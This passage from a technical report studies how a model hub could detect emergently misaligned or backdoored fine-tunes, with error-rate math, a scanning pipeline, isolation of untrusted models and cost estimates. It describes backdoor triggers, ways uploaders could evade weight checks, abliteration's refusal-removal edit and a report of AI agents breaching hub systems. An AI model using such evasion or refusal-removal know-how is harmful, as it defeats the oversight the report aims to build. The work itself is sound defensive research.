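The predictor that interprets the scores may also need rebuilding. Nghiem and colleagues trained predictors on their four smaller models and tested them on two models with 14 billion parameters, after measuring the seven directions in each larger model. On Phi-4, the best predictor missed no dangerous adapters and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same type of predictor missed 94.5% of the dangerous adapters, and another type missed all of them. Training a predictor on Qwen2.5-14B's own fine-tunes reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

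Nghiem and colleagues set up the monitor for one base model by running 2,100 short prompts to find the directions and making 12 small fine-tunes, with graded answers, to train the predictor. To cover 100 to 200 base models, a hub would need 1,200 to 2,400 fine-tunes. It would also have to start with models that these studies left out, because Qwen accounts for most new derivatives and none of the studies in the table extracted a misalignment direction from Qwen3 or any newer Qwen model.

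## How many flags would be wrong

A check that makes few mistakes in a paper's tests could still be wrong about most of the models it flags on a hub. Researchers often test on similar numbers of good and bad models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, tested each classifier on 50 good models and 50 bad ones. On a hub, harmless models probably outnumber misaligned ones by hundreds or thousands to one, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

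### Precision on a million models

Precision is the share of flags that are right. It depends on the share of models that are misaligned (p), the share of those that the check catches (c), and the false positive rate (f):

precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hub checks one million language models and 1 in 1,000 is misaligned. Suppose the check catches 85% of misaligned models and flags 2.2% of harmless ones, the rates in Bulut's weights-only test on backdoors. It would flag 850 misaligned models and about 22,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be right. If half the models were misaligned, more than 97% of its flags would be right.

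The error rates might be quite different for emergent misalignment, and the 1 in 1,000 share is an assumption. The true share could well be lower, since Schreiber and Goldstein consistently produced misalignment in only two of twelve open models, even with data chosen to cause it. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. It also shows the effect of adding a second check that has the same error rates and examines only the models the first one flagged.

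| Share misaligned | Checks | Misaligned models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One | 8,500 | 21,780 | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | Two | 7,225 | 479 | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One | 850 | 21,978 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two | 723 | 484 | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | One | 85 | 21,998 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Two | 72 | 484 | 13% |

A flag from one check multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by 0.85 / 0.022, or about 39. This is strong evidence, but it only raises odds of 1 to 999 to about 1 to 26. A second flag multiplies the odds by 39 again, to about 3 to 2. But requiring both flags misses 28% of misaligned models, compared with 15% for one check.

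The figures for two checks assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is probably too optimistic. Two checks that both respond to how far a model has moved from its base will tend to flag the same harmless models. If the second check flagged half of the first one's false alarms instead of 2.2%, about 11,000 false alarms would remain, and precision would be only 6% if 1 in 1,000 models were misaligned. A weight check followed by a check that grades the model's answers might do better than two weight checks, because the two methods have less in common.

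Catching more misaligned models would barely improve precision. If 1 in 1,000 models were misaligned, a check that caught all of them with a 2.2% false positive rate would have only 4.4% of its flags correct. For half of its flags to be correct, a check that catches 85% of misaligned models would need a false positive rate of about 0.085%, or one in 1,200 harmless models.

The existing tests are too small to demonstrate such a low rate. Bulut's 7 false alarms in 320 clean models are compatible with a true rate between about 0.9% and 4.5%. Even a check that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on about 3,500 harmless models to rule out a rate above 0.085% with 95% confidence. Rates may also be higher on real uploads than in the laboratory. Hurtado's statistic for detecting removed refusals flagged 11% of harmless public models, which would mean about 110,000 false alarms per million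 harmless models.

### Unusual training, fiction and research models

Some harmless models will stand out because their makers trained them in an unusual way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measures how strongly a weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base ranked the tokens very similarly (correlation 0.78), so the paper scores each upload against several clean fine-tunes. A related detection score still flagged two of six clean models because their training recipe didn't match. Rescaling every weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the score still detected every backdoor.

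Six models is a small sample, but a hub would face this problem constantly because uploaders use far more recipes than any set of comparison models could cover. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found weight anomalies in a harmless control model and concluded that anomalies alone do not establish malicious intent.

Models trained on fiction are another likely source of false alarms. Wang and colleagues identified the ten features in GPT-4o that most strongly controlled misalignment. Besides the toxic persona, the ten include sarcasm in fiction, conflict in fan fiction, first-person narrative and scathing reviews. Training a model to write satire or fan fiction could easily strengthen several of these features without making it give bad advice. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

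A hub couldn't safely exempt role-play models, though. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on the answers of an evil character became much more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice. They stayed in character even on harmless prompts, and kept their general abilities. Some role-play models on the hub may therefore act as villains even when somebody just wants help with a budget. A hub could reasonably distinguish these from models that play a villain only on request by asking plain questions with no character description.

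Safety researchers also upload misaligned models on purpose, usually with a warning on the model card. A flag on one of these models is accurate but adds nothing to the warning, so a hub would have to decide whether to count such flags as errors.

### Abliterated models

The largest group of awkward cases is probably models whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed. The most common technique, known as abliteration, starts by finding the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing. If r is that direction, with length 1, the edit replaces each weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal state with

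W′ = W − r rᵀW

After the edit, the layer can no longer produce output along r. If r were (0.6, 0.8) in the toy layer, the base model's output of (2, 4) would become (−0.64, 0.48), which has no component along r. The edit requires no training.

Stokel-Walker's July 2026 count of more than 6,500 such models relied on the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic". Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, reduces the procedure to a single command. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely, by keyword and through the accounts of known producers. It counted 12,182 such models published between January 2024 and March 2026, of which 3,471 were originals, 8,164 were compressed copies and 547 were merges. Producers released about 89 originals a month before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterward.

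The count is approximate, because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its decisions. It rejected 30% of the repositories the search found, so a hub that relied on keywords to recognize these models would make mistakes too.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. If 1 in 1,000 models were misaligned, uncensored models would be about 17 times as common as misaligned ones. If a check flagged every uncensored model, and none was emergently misaligned, false alarms in a million models would rise from about 22,000 to 38,000.

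A check could plausibly flag many models that have had their refusals removed, since Hurtado's weight statistic detected 72% of them. Removing refusals might also move a model along the harmlessness direction in Nghiem and colleagues' activation monitor, although they did not test this.

### Why missing refusals are a different problem

A model without refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them, while an emergently misaligned model gives them to people who asked for something else, such as what to do when they are bored. Stokel-Walker quotes Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who says that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine".

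There is decent evidence that a model can have either problem without the other. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests. Conversely, Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version did.

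The 7% shows that the boundary isn't perfectly sharp. It is above Nghiem and colleagues' 6% threshold for a dangerous adapter, but the two groups used different questions and graders, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Abliteration also leaves most other behavior alone. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) applied it to six models. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 9.9%, while its average score on tests of general ability was unchanged. Across all six models, general ability fell by 2.2% on average. False answers on a test of common misconceptions rose by 3.6 percentage points. Halloran didn't test for emergent misalignment, but these small changes don't suggest that the models became broadly malicious.

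The difference may extend to the weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero the weights most important for writing harmful answers, about 0.001% of a model's weights or fewer. The models then produced far less harmful content, even after the researchers disabled their refusals, but could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. So refusing a request and being able to write the harmful answer depend partly on different weights.

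Orgad and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as a separate failure. They found a small set of weights that contributes to it, and removing those weights before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned its narrow task. A check for emergent misalignment should ideally respond to changes in weights like these and ignore changes that affect only refusal. A hub may still want to label abliterated models, but it could do that with a different check or with the tags that most of their makers supply.

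### Safety loss in public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi's November 2026 study of public fine-tunes shows how hard it is to guess a model's safety from its purpose. They scored each model on 15 public benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests and general ability. On average, safety fell by 4.9 points among Llama-3.2-1B derivatives and by 2.3 points among four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, but rose by 1.4 points among four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B.

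The results for individual models were more surprising. An abliterated Llama-3.2-1B lost only 1.9 safety points, partly because the official version scored just 55.8 out of 100. A Qwen3-1.7B derivative trained on harmful data lost 2.7. Sushi-Coder, a coding model from the same Qwen base, lost 13.5. Another Qwen3-1.7B derivative, made for calling software functions, gained 18.5 points but also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests.

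Three language models graded the answers and all agreed on only 22%, so differences of one or two points mean little. The scores mostly measure compliance with harmful requests, so they can't replace the assumed 1 in 1,000 in the precision formula.

Han and Takahashi also found that an internal measurement predicted models' behavior poorly, which is a reason for caution about internal checks. They compared each model's refusal direction with that of its official base model. Among the Llama-3.2-1B models, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but across 20 models it was only weakly related to the overall loss in scores. Sushi-Coder's refusal direction had barely moved. This is one of the few comparisons between an internal measurement and the behavior of models that strangers uploaded. A direction chosen for misalignment might work better, but success on laboratory fine-tunes is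 not enough to show that it would.

### What a check would miss

A model that misbehaves only after a trigger phrase may look normal on every prompt the hub tries. Quantization or merging can hide a small weight change. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* demonstrated that an uploader who knows the check can train against it without weakening a backdoor.

### Matched broad and narrow fine-tunes

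A check for broad misalignment should distinguish models that give bad advice in one field from those that misbehave everywhere, even when both were trained on bad advice. The Hugging Face user cds-jb has published pairs of adapters for testing this. *em-unsafe_diy-narrow* describes a pair for Qwen3-14B, both trained with the same settings on the same 6,000 examples of dangerous home-repair advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the broadly misaligned adapter. To produce the narrow one, cds-jb added a penalty whenever the model's probabilities on a set of well-behaved general answers drifted from those of the base model.

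The penalty worked as *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* would predict. Across 50 answers to each of eight general questions, the broad twin was misaligned 19.8% of the time and the narrow twin 0.3%, or about one answer in 400. cds-jb attributes even those to grader mistakes. On home-repair questions, the narrow twin was still misaligned 28.7% of the time. In one answer, it explained how to join bare wires by twisting them together and taping them.

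Other adapters in the suite, including *em bad medical broad* and *em risky financial narrow*, cover medicine and finance. The training data in *Emergent Misalignment Organisms* also covers legal advice, parenting and driving, though cds-jb restricts access to it.

If a check flags both twins, it is probably responding to the topic or to bad advice in general. If it flags only the broad twin, it may be detecting broad misalignment. But the penalty keeps the narrow twin close to the base model on general questions, so a check that uses such questions could pass that twin just because its activations have hardly changed. The pairs are therefore likely to be a harder test for weight checks than for activation checks.

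The narrow twin is also unsafe, since a user who follows its wiring advice could start a fire. Measuring false positives would require a third adapter, trained on good answers to the same home-repair questions.

### A fair trial on real uploads

Tests on laboratory pairs cannot show how a check would perform on the variety of models on a real hub. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of language-model derivatives, including obscure ones with empty model cards. They would have to fix the threshold before seeing the sample, then grade answers from every model in it, because grading only the flagged models would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses.

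The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues point out that measured rates depend on the questions, the grader and the score thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. Testing each model's official base in the same way would help separate the uploader's changes from what was already there. The researchers should count abliterated, role-play and research models separately, so that readers can judge which flags were mistakes.

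A random sample of 3,500 models would be large enough to measure a low false positive rate, but if 1 in 1,000 models were misaligned, it would contain only three or four misaligned ones. To estimate what share of misaligned models the check catches, the researchers would have to add known examples. These should preferably come from people who did not help design the check, and cover a range of base models, ranks and training data. The random sample would still help estimate how common misalignment is. If careful grading found no misaligned models among the 3,500, the true share would probably be below about 1 in 1,200.

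## Where a new check would fit in the pipeline

A hub could add misalignment checks after its existing file scans without changing how people upload models. Hugging Face already has the first two stages in this table, and the other four are proposed.

| Stage | Status | What happens | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | In use | The hub records a new version of the repository | Version identifier and file hashes |
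| File scans | In use | Scanners look for malware, unsafe code and leaked keys | A result for each file |
| Sorting | Proposed | The scanner skips known files and finds the base model | A queue of new weights, each with its base |
| Weight check | Proposed | The scanner compares ΔW with reference directions | A score and a compact summary of ΔW |
| Forward-pass check | Proposed | The scanner runs some of the models on fixed prompts | Average activations and a second score |
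| Publication | Proposed | The hub shows the scores on the model's page | A dated record that other software can read |

### From commit to score

Hugging Face can already notify another program of each commit through a webhook, an automatic message to an address the subscriber chooses. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, the message includes identifiers for the old and new versions. The hub also sends a message when an owner makes a private repository public. A scanner should respond to that message too, because an uploader may finish a model in private and publish it without a new commit.

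The scanner should download the exact version that the message identifies, not whatever is newest by the time it starts, because the owner could change the files in between. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a similar flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. Diffusers checked a repository's settings in one request and loaded the model in another, so an owner could change the files in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them. Hugging Face fixed this in May 2026.

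If a file scan finds malware, the misalignment check can wait until the owner removes the file. But a file without a badge could still contain malware, because Hugging Face's scan may be unfinished or may have failed. The later stages should therefore treat every file as untrusted.

The sorting stage looks up each weight file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, to see whether the scanner has already checked an identical file. For new files, it confirms that the repository holds a language model and identifies the base model. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan et al., 2025) describes a system that uses a similar sequence to save storage space. The system hashes whole files, then individual weight matrices, and then looks for the base model in the model card. If the card doesn't identify it, the system counts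 how many bits differ between the upload's weights and those of possible bases. This comparison was 93.5% accurate at telling whether two models belonged to the same family. The difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 is close to the threshold for a match, so a scanner would need a finer comparison before subtracting one model's weights from another's.

The same system stores each derivative as a compressed difference from its base, which cut storage for 1,742 models by almost half. A hub that did this to save money would also have done much of the preparation for a weight check, because it would already have matched most derivatives with their bases.

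The weight check can use a fairly low threshold, because the forward-pass check will remove some of its false alarms. The hub should run the forward-pass check on any model with a high weight score, and on all popular models, since the weight check will miss some misaligned ones. If the forward-pass score is also high, the hub should grade some of the model's answers and have a person read them before it contacts the uploader.

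A misalignment check doesn't need to delay an upload, but the hub should keep its result separate from the existing scan status, because other companies' software acts on that status. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives customers a policy that rejects any model whose scan is unfinished or whose result is not "SAFE". If a slow misalignment check were part of the same scan, companies using this policy couldn't download a new model until the check finished.

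### Running a stranger's model

A scanner only has to copy numbers out of a safetensors file to read it. Running the model also requires a program that uses those numbers, and an uploader may be able to influence that program.

The most direct way for an uploader to run code on a user's computer is to include custom code with the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting that allows or forbids a repository's own Python files, but forbidding them has not always been enough. *CVE-2026-5241* (INCIBE, 2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a version of Transformers that, for one type of model, took this setting from the uploader's configuration file. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports another bug that let a single entry in the configuration file run code on the computer of anyone who loaded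 the model. According to *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) and *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), AI agents running on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, beginning with the processing of an uploaded dataset.

A misalignment check can avoid much of this risk because a derivative usually has the same structure as its base model. The scanner can build the base model from code that the hub maintains and then copy in the derivative's weights. It never has to run the uploader's Python files or use the uploader's configuration to decide what to load. For an adapter, it needs only a few settings, such as the rank and scaling factor, and it can reject implausible values. If an upload's arrays don't fit the base model, as will happen with some unusual models, the scanner should mark the upload "not checked"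 and give the reason.

The remaining software could still have bugs, so forward passes should run on isolated machines. One machine would download the files and verify their hashes without loading the model. A second machine, with a GPU, would receive a read-only copy. It would have no network connection, passwords or keys, and would return only a fixed number of activations. The hub would wipe it before the next upload, which for adapters would mean reloading the base model every time. The hub could run adapters in batches instead, but then one malicious file might be able to falsify the results for the rest of its batch.

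Working offline is practical, since companies can download models from Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalog for use on their own machines, and then run them without an internet connection. An activation check also generates no text, so the model cannot issue commands during it.

A container, a common way to separate programs that share a machine, is not enough isolation by itself. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's software for connecting containers to GPUs that could let a malicious container take full control of the host machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments and that Nvidia had released a fix. A hub would build its own containers, so it might not have been exposed to this flaw, but using separate machines only for scanning would reduce the damage from a similar one.

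### Storing results by file hash

Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that a repository holds only a small pointer to each large file, and that the pointer includes the file's SHA-256 hash. Two files with the same hash are practically certain to be identical, so a scanner can use the hash to recognize a copy without downloading it, and reuse the earlier result.

Wang, Lan and colleagues found that 1,182,818 of the hub's 5,688,779 model files, or 21%, were duplicates, often because people had re-uploaded a popular base model unchanged. The duplicates made up only 8.2% of the data, so skipping them would reduce the amount of data a check has to read by less than the file count suggests.

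The hub already looks up VirusTotal results by file hash, so it doesn't have to send VirusTotal the file, as xcid and bquintero explain. But a lookup can only find results for files that someone has already analyzed, so it would find none for a new fine-tune, which has a new hash.

A hub may need more than one hash to identify what a scanner has checked. If an uploader doubles an adapter's scaling factor, the weight delta doubles, but the adapter file and its hash stay the same, because the factor is in the configuration file. The hub should therefore store an adapter's result under the combined hashes of the adapter, its settings and the base model. For a model split into several shards, it should use the hashes of all the shards.

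An uploader can also change a file's hash without changing the model, for example by editing a note in the safetensors header. If the hub hashed each weight matrix separately, as Wang, Lan and colleagues do, it would still recognize the weights.

### Rescanning when a reference changes

JFrog rescans public models every few hours, but a misalignment check doesn't need to run on a schedule, because the result should stay the same unless the weights or the check change. A stored score goes out of date when the hub adopts a better misalignment direction, but even then the hub may not have to run the model again.

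The activation score is Δ · d, where Δ is the average shift in the activations and d is the direction. In the toy layer, Δ was (0.55, 1.1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) gave a score of 1.21. If researchers replaced the direction with (0.8, 0.6), the hub could use the stored Δ alone to calculate the new score, 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.10. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, storing Δ for every layer takes about 262 KB at two bytes per number, or 262 GB for a million such models. The hub would have to run the models again only if it changed the prompts or the point at which it records the activations.

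A full weight delta is too large to keep in this way, but the hub could store a random sketch of it, which is a list of k numbers that are each a random mixture of the delta's entries. If the hub sketches a new reference direction with the same random mixtures, the cosine similarity between the two sketches typically differs from the true similarity between the delta and the direction by about 1/√k. With 10,000 numbers the error is about 0.01, which is too large if the similarities that matter are near 0.02, as they were in Nadaf's tests. With a million numbers the error falls to 0.001, and the sketch takes up 2 MB. The scanner would have to compute other statistics, such as singular values, when it first reads the weights.

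A new direction could raise a model's score even if the uploader has changed nothing. The hub should therefore keep the old score and show which version of the check produced each score.

### Who runs the check

Hugging Face could run the check itself, or an outside scanner could run it and report the results, as JFrog and Protect AI do for malware.

| | The hub runs the check | An outside scanner reports |
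|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Reads its own storage | Downloads them |
| Private repositories | Could offer owners a check | Normally has no access |
| Deleted base models | May still have a copy | Has one only if it saved it |
| Knowledge of misalignment | Has to build it up | Can specialize |
| Possible conflict of interest | Judges its own users' models | May be selling a scanner |

The outside route would be quicker to start. Hugging Face invites other scanning companies to get in touch and has redesigned its website to make room for their results. Each webhook is limited to 1,000 messages a day, and the hub gains more than 2,000 repositories a day, so to be notified of every upload, a partner would need the subscription to all models that Hugging Face offers on request. For a small trial, researchers could use a webhook to start a job on Hugging Face's own machines whenever chosen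 accounts change a model.

An outside scanner also has access to fewer models. *Scan a Hugging Face Model* notes that Palo Alto Networks' scanner does not support private repositories, so it can't check a model before the owner publishes it. Different scanners may also give different results for the same file. JFrog warns customers that it can classify a model as malicious when Hugging Face does not label it dangerous, and vice versa.

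The two routes can be combined. Cisco, for example, provides both the scanning platform and the antivirus engine for the hub's malware scan. For misalignment, the best arrangement is probably for the hub to take the measurements and outside researchers to supply and test the reference directions. With the stored activation shifts and sketches, a research group could try a new direction on a million models without downloading any of them. The hub would have to limit access to this data, since an uploader could use it to practice evading the check.

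### A score instead of "safe" or "unsafe"

A label such as "infected" works reasonably well for known malware, because the file either contains it or doesn't. But a misalignment check only provides evidence about how likely a model is to behave badly. With the error rates assumed earlier, most "unsafe" labels from a single check would be wrong, and companies that blocked every model with that label would lose access to many harmless ones. "Safe" would be misleading too, because the check misses some misaligned models.

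The hub could publish a record like this invented one instead:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the file, with the date of the check |
| Base model | Official chat release, confirmed from the weights |
| Check | Activation check, version 3 |
| Result | Scores higher than 97% of 400 harmless fine-tunes of the same base |
| Uncertainty | 95% to 98% |
| Not covered | Hidden triggers and the uploader's chat template |

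A comparison with harmless fine-tunes is easier to understand than a raw score such as 0.26, and it accounts for differences between base models. In this example, 12 of the 400 harmless models (3%) scored higher than the upload. The uncertainty range reflects only the limited number of comparison models. It doesn't cover the chance that the scanner chose the wrong base, or that the uploader used an unusual training recipe not found among the 400 models. The page should also make clear that the result doesn't mean the model has a 97% chance of being misaligned.

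Hugging Face already has a format for publishing numerical test results. Its *Evaluation Results* describes a small file that records a score, the test's version, the date, the source and any notes. Anyone can propose a result for any model, and the model's page shows it as "community-provided" while the proposal is open. A result gets a "verified" badge if someone ran the test on Hugging Face's machines with a particular evaluation tool.

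The format would need some changes for a misalignment check. It has no field for uncertainty, and results are stored in the model's own repository, where the owner could probably remove unfavorable ones. The hub should store misalignment scores itself and make them available to other software, as it already does for file scans, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*. A company could then check a model's score against its own threshold before downloading it.

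## What scanning the whole hub would cost

At late-2026 prices, the machine time to run a fixed set of prompts through roughly 1.1 million language models would probably cost less than $100,000. People's time would cost more, because someone has to prepare reference material for each base model and look at the models that the checks flag. Several inputs to these estimates have no published source and are marked as assumed.

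### One model with 7 billion parameters

The scanner has to load a model's weights and then run the prompts. For each token it reads, a model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Running 100 prompts of 200 tokens each through a model with 7 billion parameters takes 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 20,000 = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. An H100, an older Nvidia data-center GPU that is still widely rented, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, the prompts take 0.7 seconds. Loading the model's 14 GB file at an assumed 1 GB per second takes 14 seconds, so the GPU is idle about 95% of the time.

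Scanning all 3.27 million public repositories on the hub would take about 13,600 GPU-hours if each held a model like this one and took 15 seconds to scan.

### What a GPU-hour costs

Scanning the whole hub would cost about $40,000 at $2.95 an hour for an H100, the price on 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Other prices vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a gap in mid-October between what customers paid and what providers advertised. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated this October, lists Amazon's price for capacity reserved and paid for in advance. The highest price is from Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), written for Akash, a company that rents out GPUs.

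| H100 price | Dollars per hour | Cost of 13,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions, mid-October | 2.74 | $37,000 |
| Implied price, 28 November | 2.95 | $40,000 |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | 3.53 | $48,000 |
| Amazon, prepaid | 5.97 | $81,000 |
| Most expensive large cloud provider | 12.29 | $167,000 |

Newer GPUs would be a poor choice for this job. The B200 rents for $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as the H100, and would spend even more of its time waiting for files. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the H100's price under one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

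The estimates below use $2.95.

### How much data the hub holds

Because loading takes most of the time, the cost depends mainly on model size. Faisal reports that the 226,310 GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan held 2.56 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), an average of 11.3 GB each. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that the company moved 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes to a new storage system, a higher average of 40 GB each. At those averages, 3.27 million repositories would hold between 37 and 131 petabytes.

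The hub as a whole holds much more. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Chaumond (2026), wrote on 2 June that its total storage had doubled in five months and would pass one exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes, before the end of the year. At that growth rate, passing an exabyte by then would require a June total of at least about 380 petabytes. Chaumond did not say how much of the total was models. The hub also stores datasets, private repositories and old versions of files.

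Even at an upper limit of one exabyte, a scan would be affordable. Reading it all at 1 GB per second would take about 278,000 machine-hours, or $820,000 if every machine had an H100 attached. A misalignment check would never need to read that much, since most of the data is either not a language model or not the current version of one.

### A mix of sizes

Language models make up perhaps 1.1 million of the repositories, by the rough estimate given earlier. The next table assumes a mix of sizes chosen to average 11.3 GB, the same average as for GGUF repositories. That match is only a sanity check, because a GGUF repository often holds several compressed copies of one model.

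| Type of upload | Number (assumed) | Data to load for each | GPU-seconds for each | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a 7-billion-parameter base | 400,000 | 14 GB, nearly all of it the base | 14.7 | 1,640 |
| 1 billion parameters | 350,000 | 2 GB | 2.1 | 200 |
| 7 billion parameters | 280,000 | 14 GB | 14.7 | 1,140 |
| 32 billion parameters | 60,000 | 64 GB | 67 | 1,120 |
| 200 billion parameters | 10,000 | 400 GB | 420 | 1,170 |
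| All | 1,100,000 | | | 5,270 |

At $2.95 an hour, 5,270 GPU-hours cost about $15,500. The 10,000 largest models are fewer than 1% of the total but take 22% of the GPU-hours. Each needs a server with eight GPUs, and the table assumes that every GPU loads its own eighth of the weights at 1 GB per second. If all eight shared one connection of that speed, loading each model would take more than six minutes, and these models would take about 8,900 GPU-hours instead of 1,170.

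Isolating the uploads costs more than running the prompts. If wiping the machine before each upload leaves its GPU idle for a minute (an assumed figure), isolation adds 19,500 GPU-hours and brings the total to about 24,800, or $73,000. With 100 GPUs, the scan would take ten days.

The hub could save about $24,000 of this by checking adapters in batches of 100, since it would load the base model and wipe the machine only once per batch. But checking adapters one at a time is more secure, which seems worth the extra $24,000.

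### Weight checks

A weight check needs no GPU, but it must read every weight it compares. The 1.1 million models in the assumed mix hold about 12.5 petabytes, which would take 3,500 machine-hours to read at 1 GB per second. At an assumed $1 an hour for an ordinary server, that would cost $3,500. Comparing a weight delta with a reference direction takes only a few operations per weight, so it adds little. The scanner should process derivatives of the same base one after another, so it can keep the base model in memory instead of rereading it each time.

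Adapters are almost free. All 400,000 of them add up to 13.6 terabytes, which one machine could read in under four hours.

Some statistics take longer to compute. Finding every singular value of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes roughly 10¹² operations. A model with 32 layers and four such attention matrices per layer has 128 of them, so a server performing an assumed 10¹² operations per second would need about two minutes. That is roughly nine times as long as reading the file takes, but it still costs only four cents. For an adapter, the scanner can save time by computing the singular values of the product directly from the two small matrices, without multiplying them out.

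Scanning from outside the hub would add the cost of moving the data. If sending data out of the hub's storage costs one cent per gigabyte (assumed), moving 12.5 petabytes would cost $125,000, more than all the GPU time. This is a good reason for the hub to take the measurements itself, or to let outside scanners run their software next to its storage. Sampling 100 to 300 MB of each model would also reduce the cost, but would leave less of the weight delta to compare.

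The activation shifts and weight sketches for 1.1 million models would take up about 2.5 terabytes. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists public storage from $12 per terabyte a month, so storing these results would use space the hub could sell for about $30 a month.

### Graded answers

Grading a model's answers costs more than reading its activations, even though a GPU can generate many answers at once. If an H100 generates 5,000 tokens a second from a 7-billion-parameter model (an assumed rate) and every answer reaches the maximum length of 600 tokens, it would take about 9 seconds to generate the 72 answers that Nghiem and colleagues used and 161 seconds to generate the 1,344 that Haseeb and Tahir used.

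The grader is the larger expense. Assuming it reads 1,000 tokens per answer, including the question and its instructions, at $1 per million tokens, it costs 7 cents per model for the short test and $1.34 for the long one. A cheaper grader might make more mistakes.

| Work on one 7-billion-parameter model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Read the weights | $0.004 |
| Run 100 prompts | $0.012 |
| Run 100 prompts, then wipe the machine | $0.06 |
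| Write and grade 72 answers | $0.08 |
| Write and grade 1,344 answers | $1.48 |
| A person reviews a flag | $30 |

Across the assumed mix of models, the short test would cost about $88,000 and the long one about $1.65 million. The hub could afford to run the short test on every model, but its 72 answers can easily miss rare misbehavior. The hub would probably do better to skip it and give the long test only to models that another check has flagged.

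### Reviewing the flags

The last row of the table is based on a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each flag and costs $60 an hour. One review therefore costs $30, about as much as running the prompts on nearly 500 models, including the minute for wiping the machine.

With the error rates and the 1 in 1,000 share of misaligned models assumed earlier, one check would flag about 25,100 of the 1.1 million models. Reviewing them would take 12,600 hours, about a year's work for seven people, and cost $753,000.

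Running the long graded test as a second check before human review would save much more than it cost. Testing the 25,100 flagged models would cost about $39,000, including the time to reload each one and wipe the machine. If the second check had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first check's, about 1,330 flags would remain and cost $40,000 to review. If it repeated half of the first check's false alarms, about 12,900 flags would remain and cost $386,000 to review.

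Thirty minutes may be too short because it leaves no time for a dispute with the uploader. It is enough to read some answers and compare the model card with any training data the uploader has published.

### Reference material for each base model

The hub would have to make 2,400 small fine-tunes to set up Nghiem and colleagues' monitor for 200 base models. These would cost about $7,000 in total, assuming one GPU-hour each. Grading their answers would add $3,500, assuming 72 answers from each of 20 saved copies per fine-tune. Large base models would cost more, roughly in proportion to their size, but there are fewer of them.

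The monitor has to be tested on each new base model, because good results on one model may not carry over to another, and this testing is the expensive part. If a person spends eight hours on each base model at an assumed $60 an hour, testing the 200 base models adds $96,000. That brings the total for reference material to about $107,000, which is more than the forward passes on all 1.1 million models would cost.

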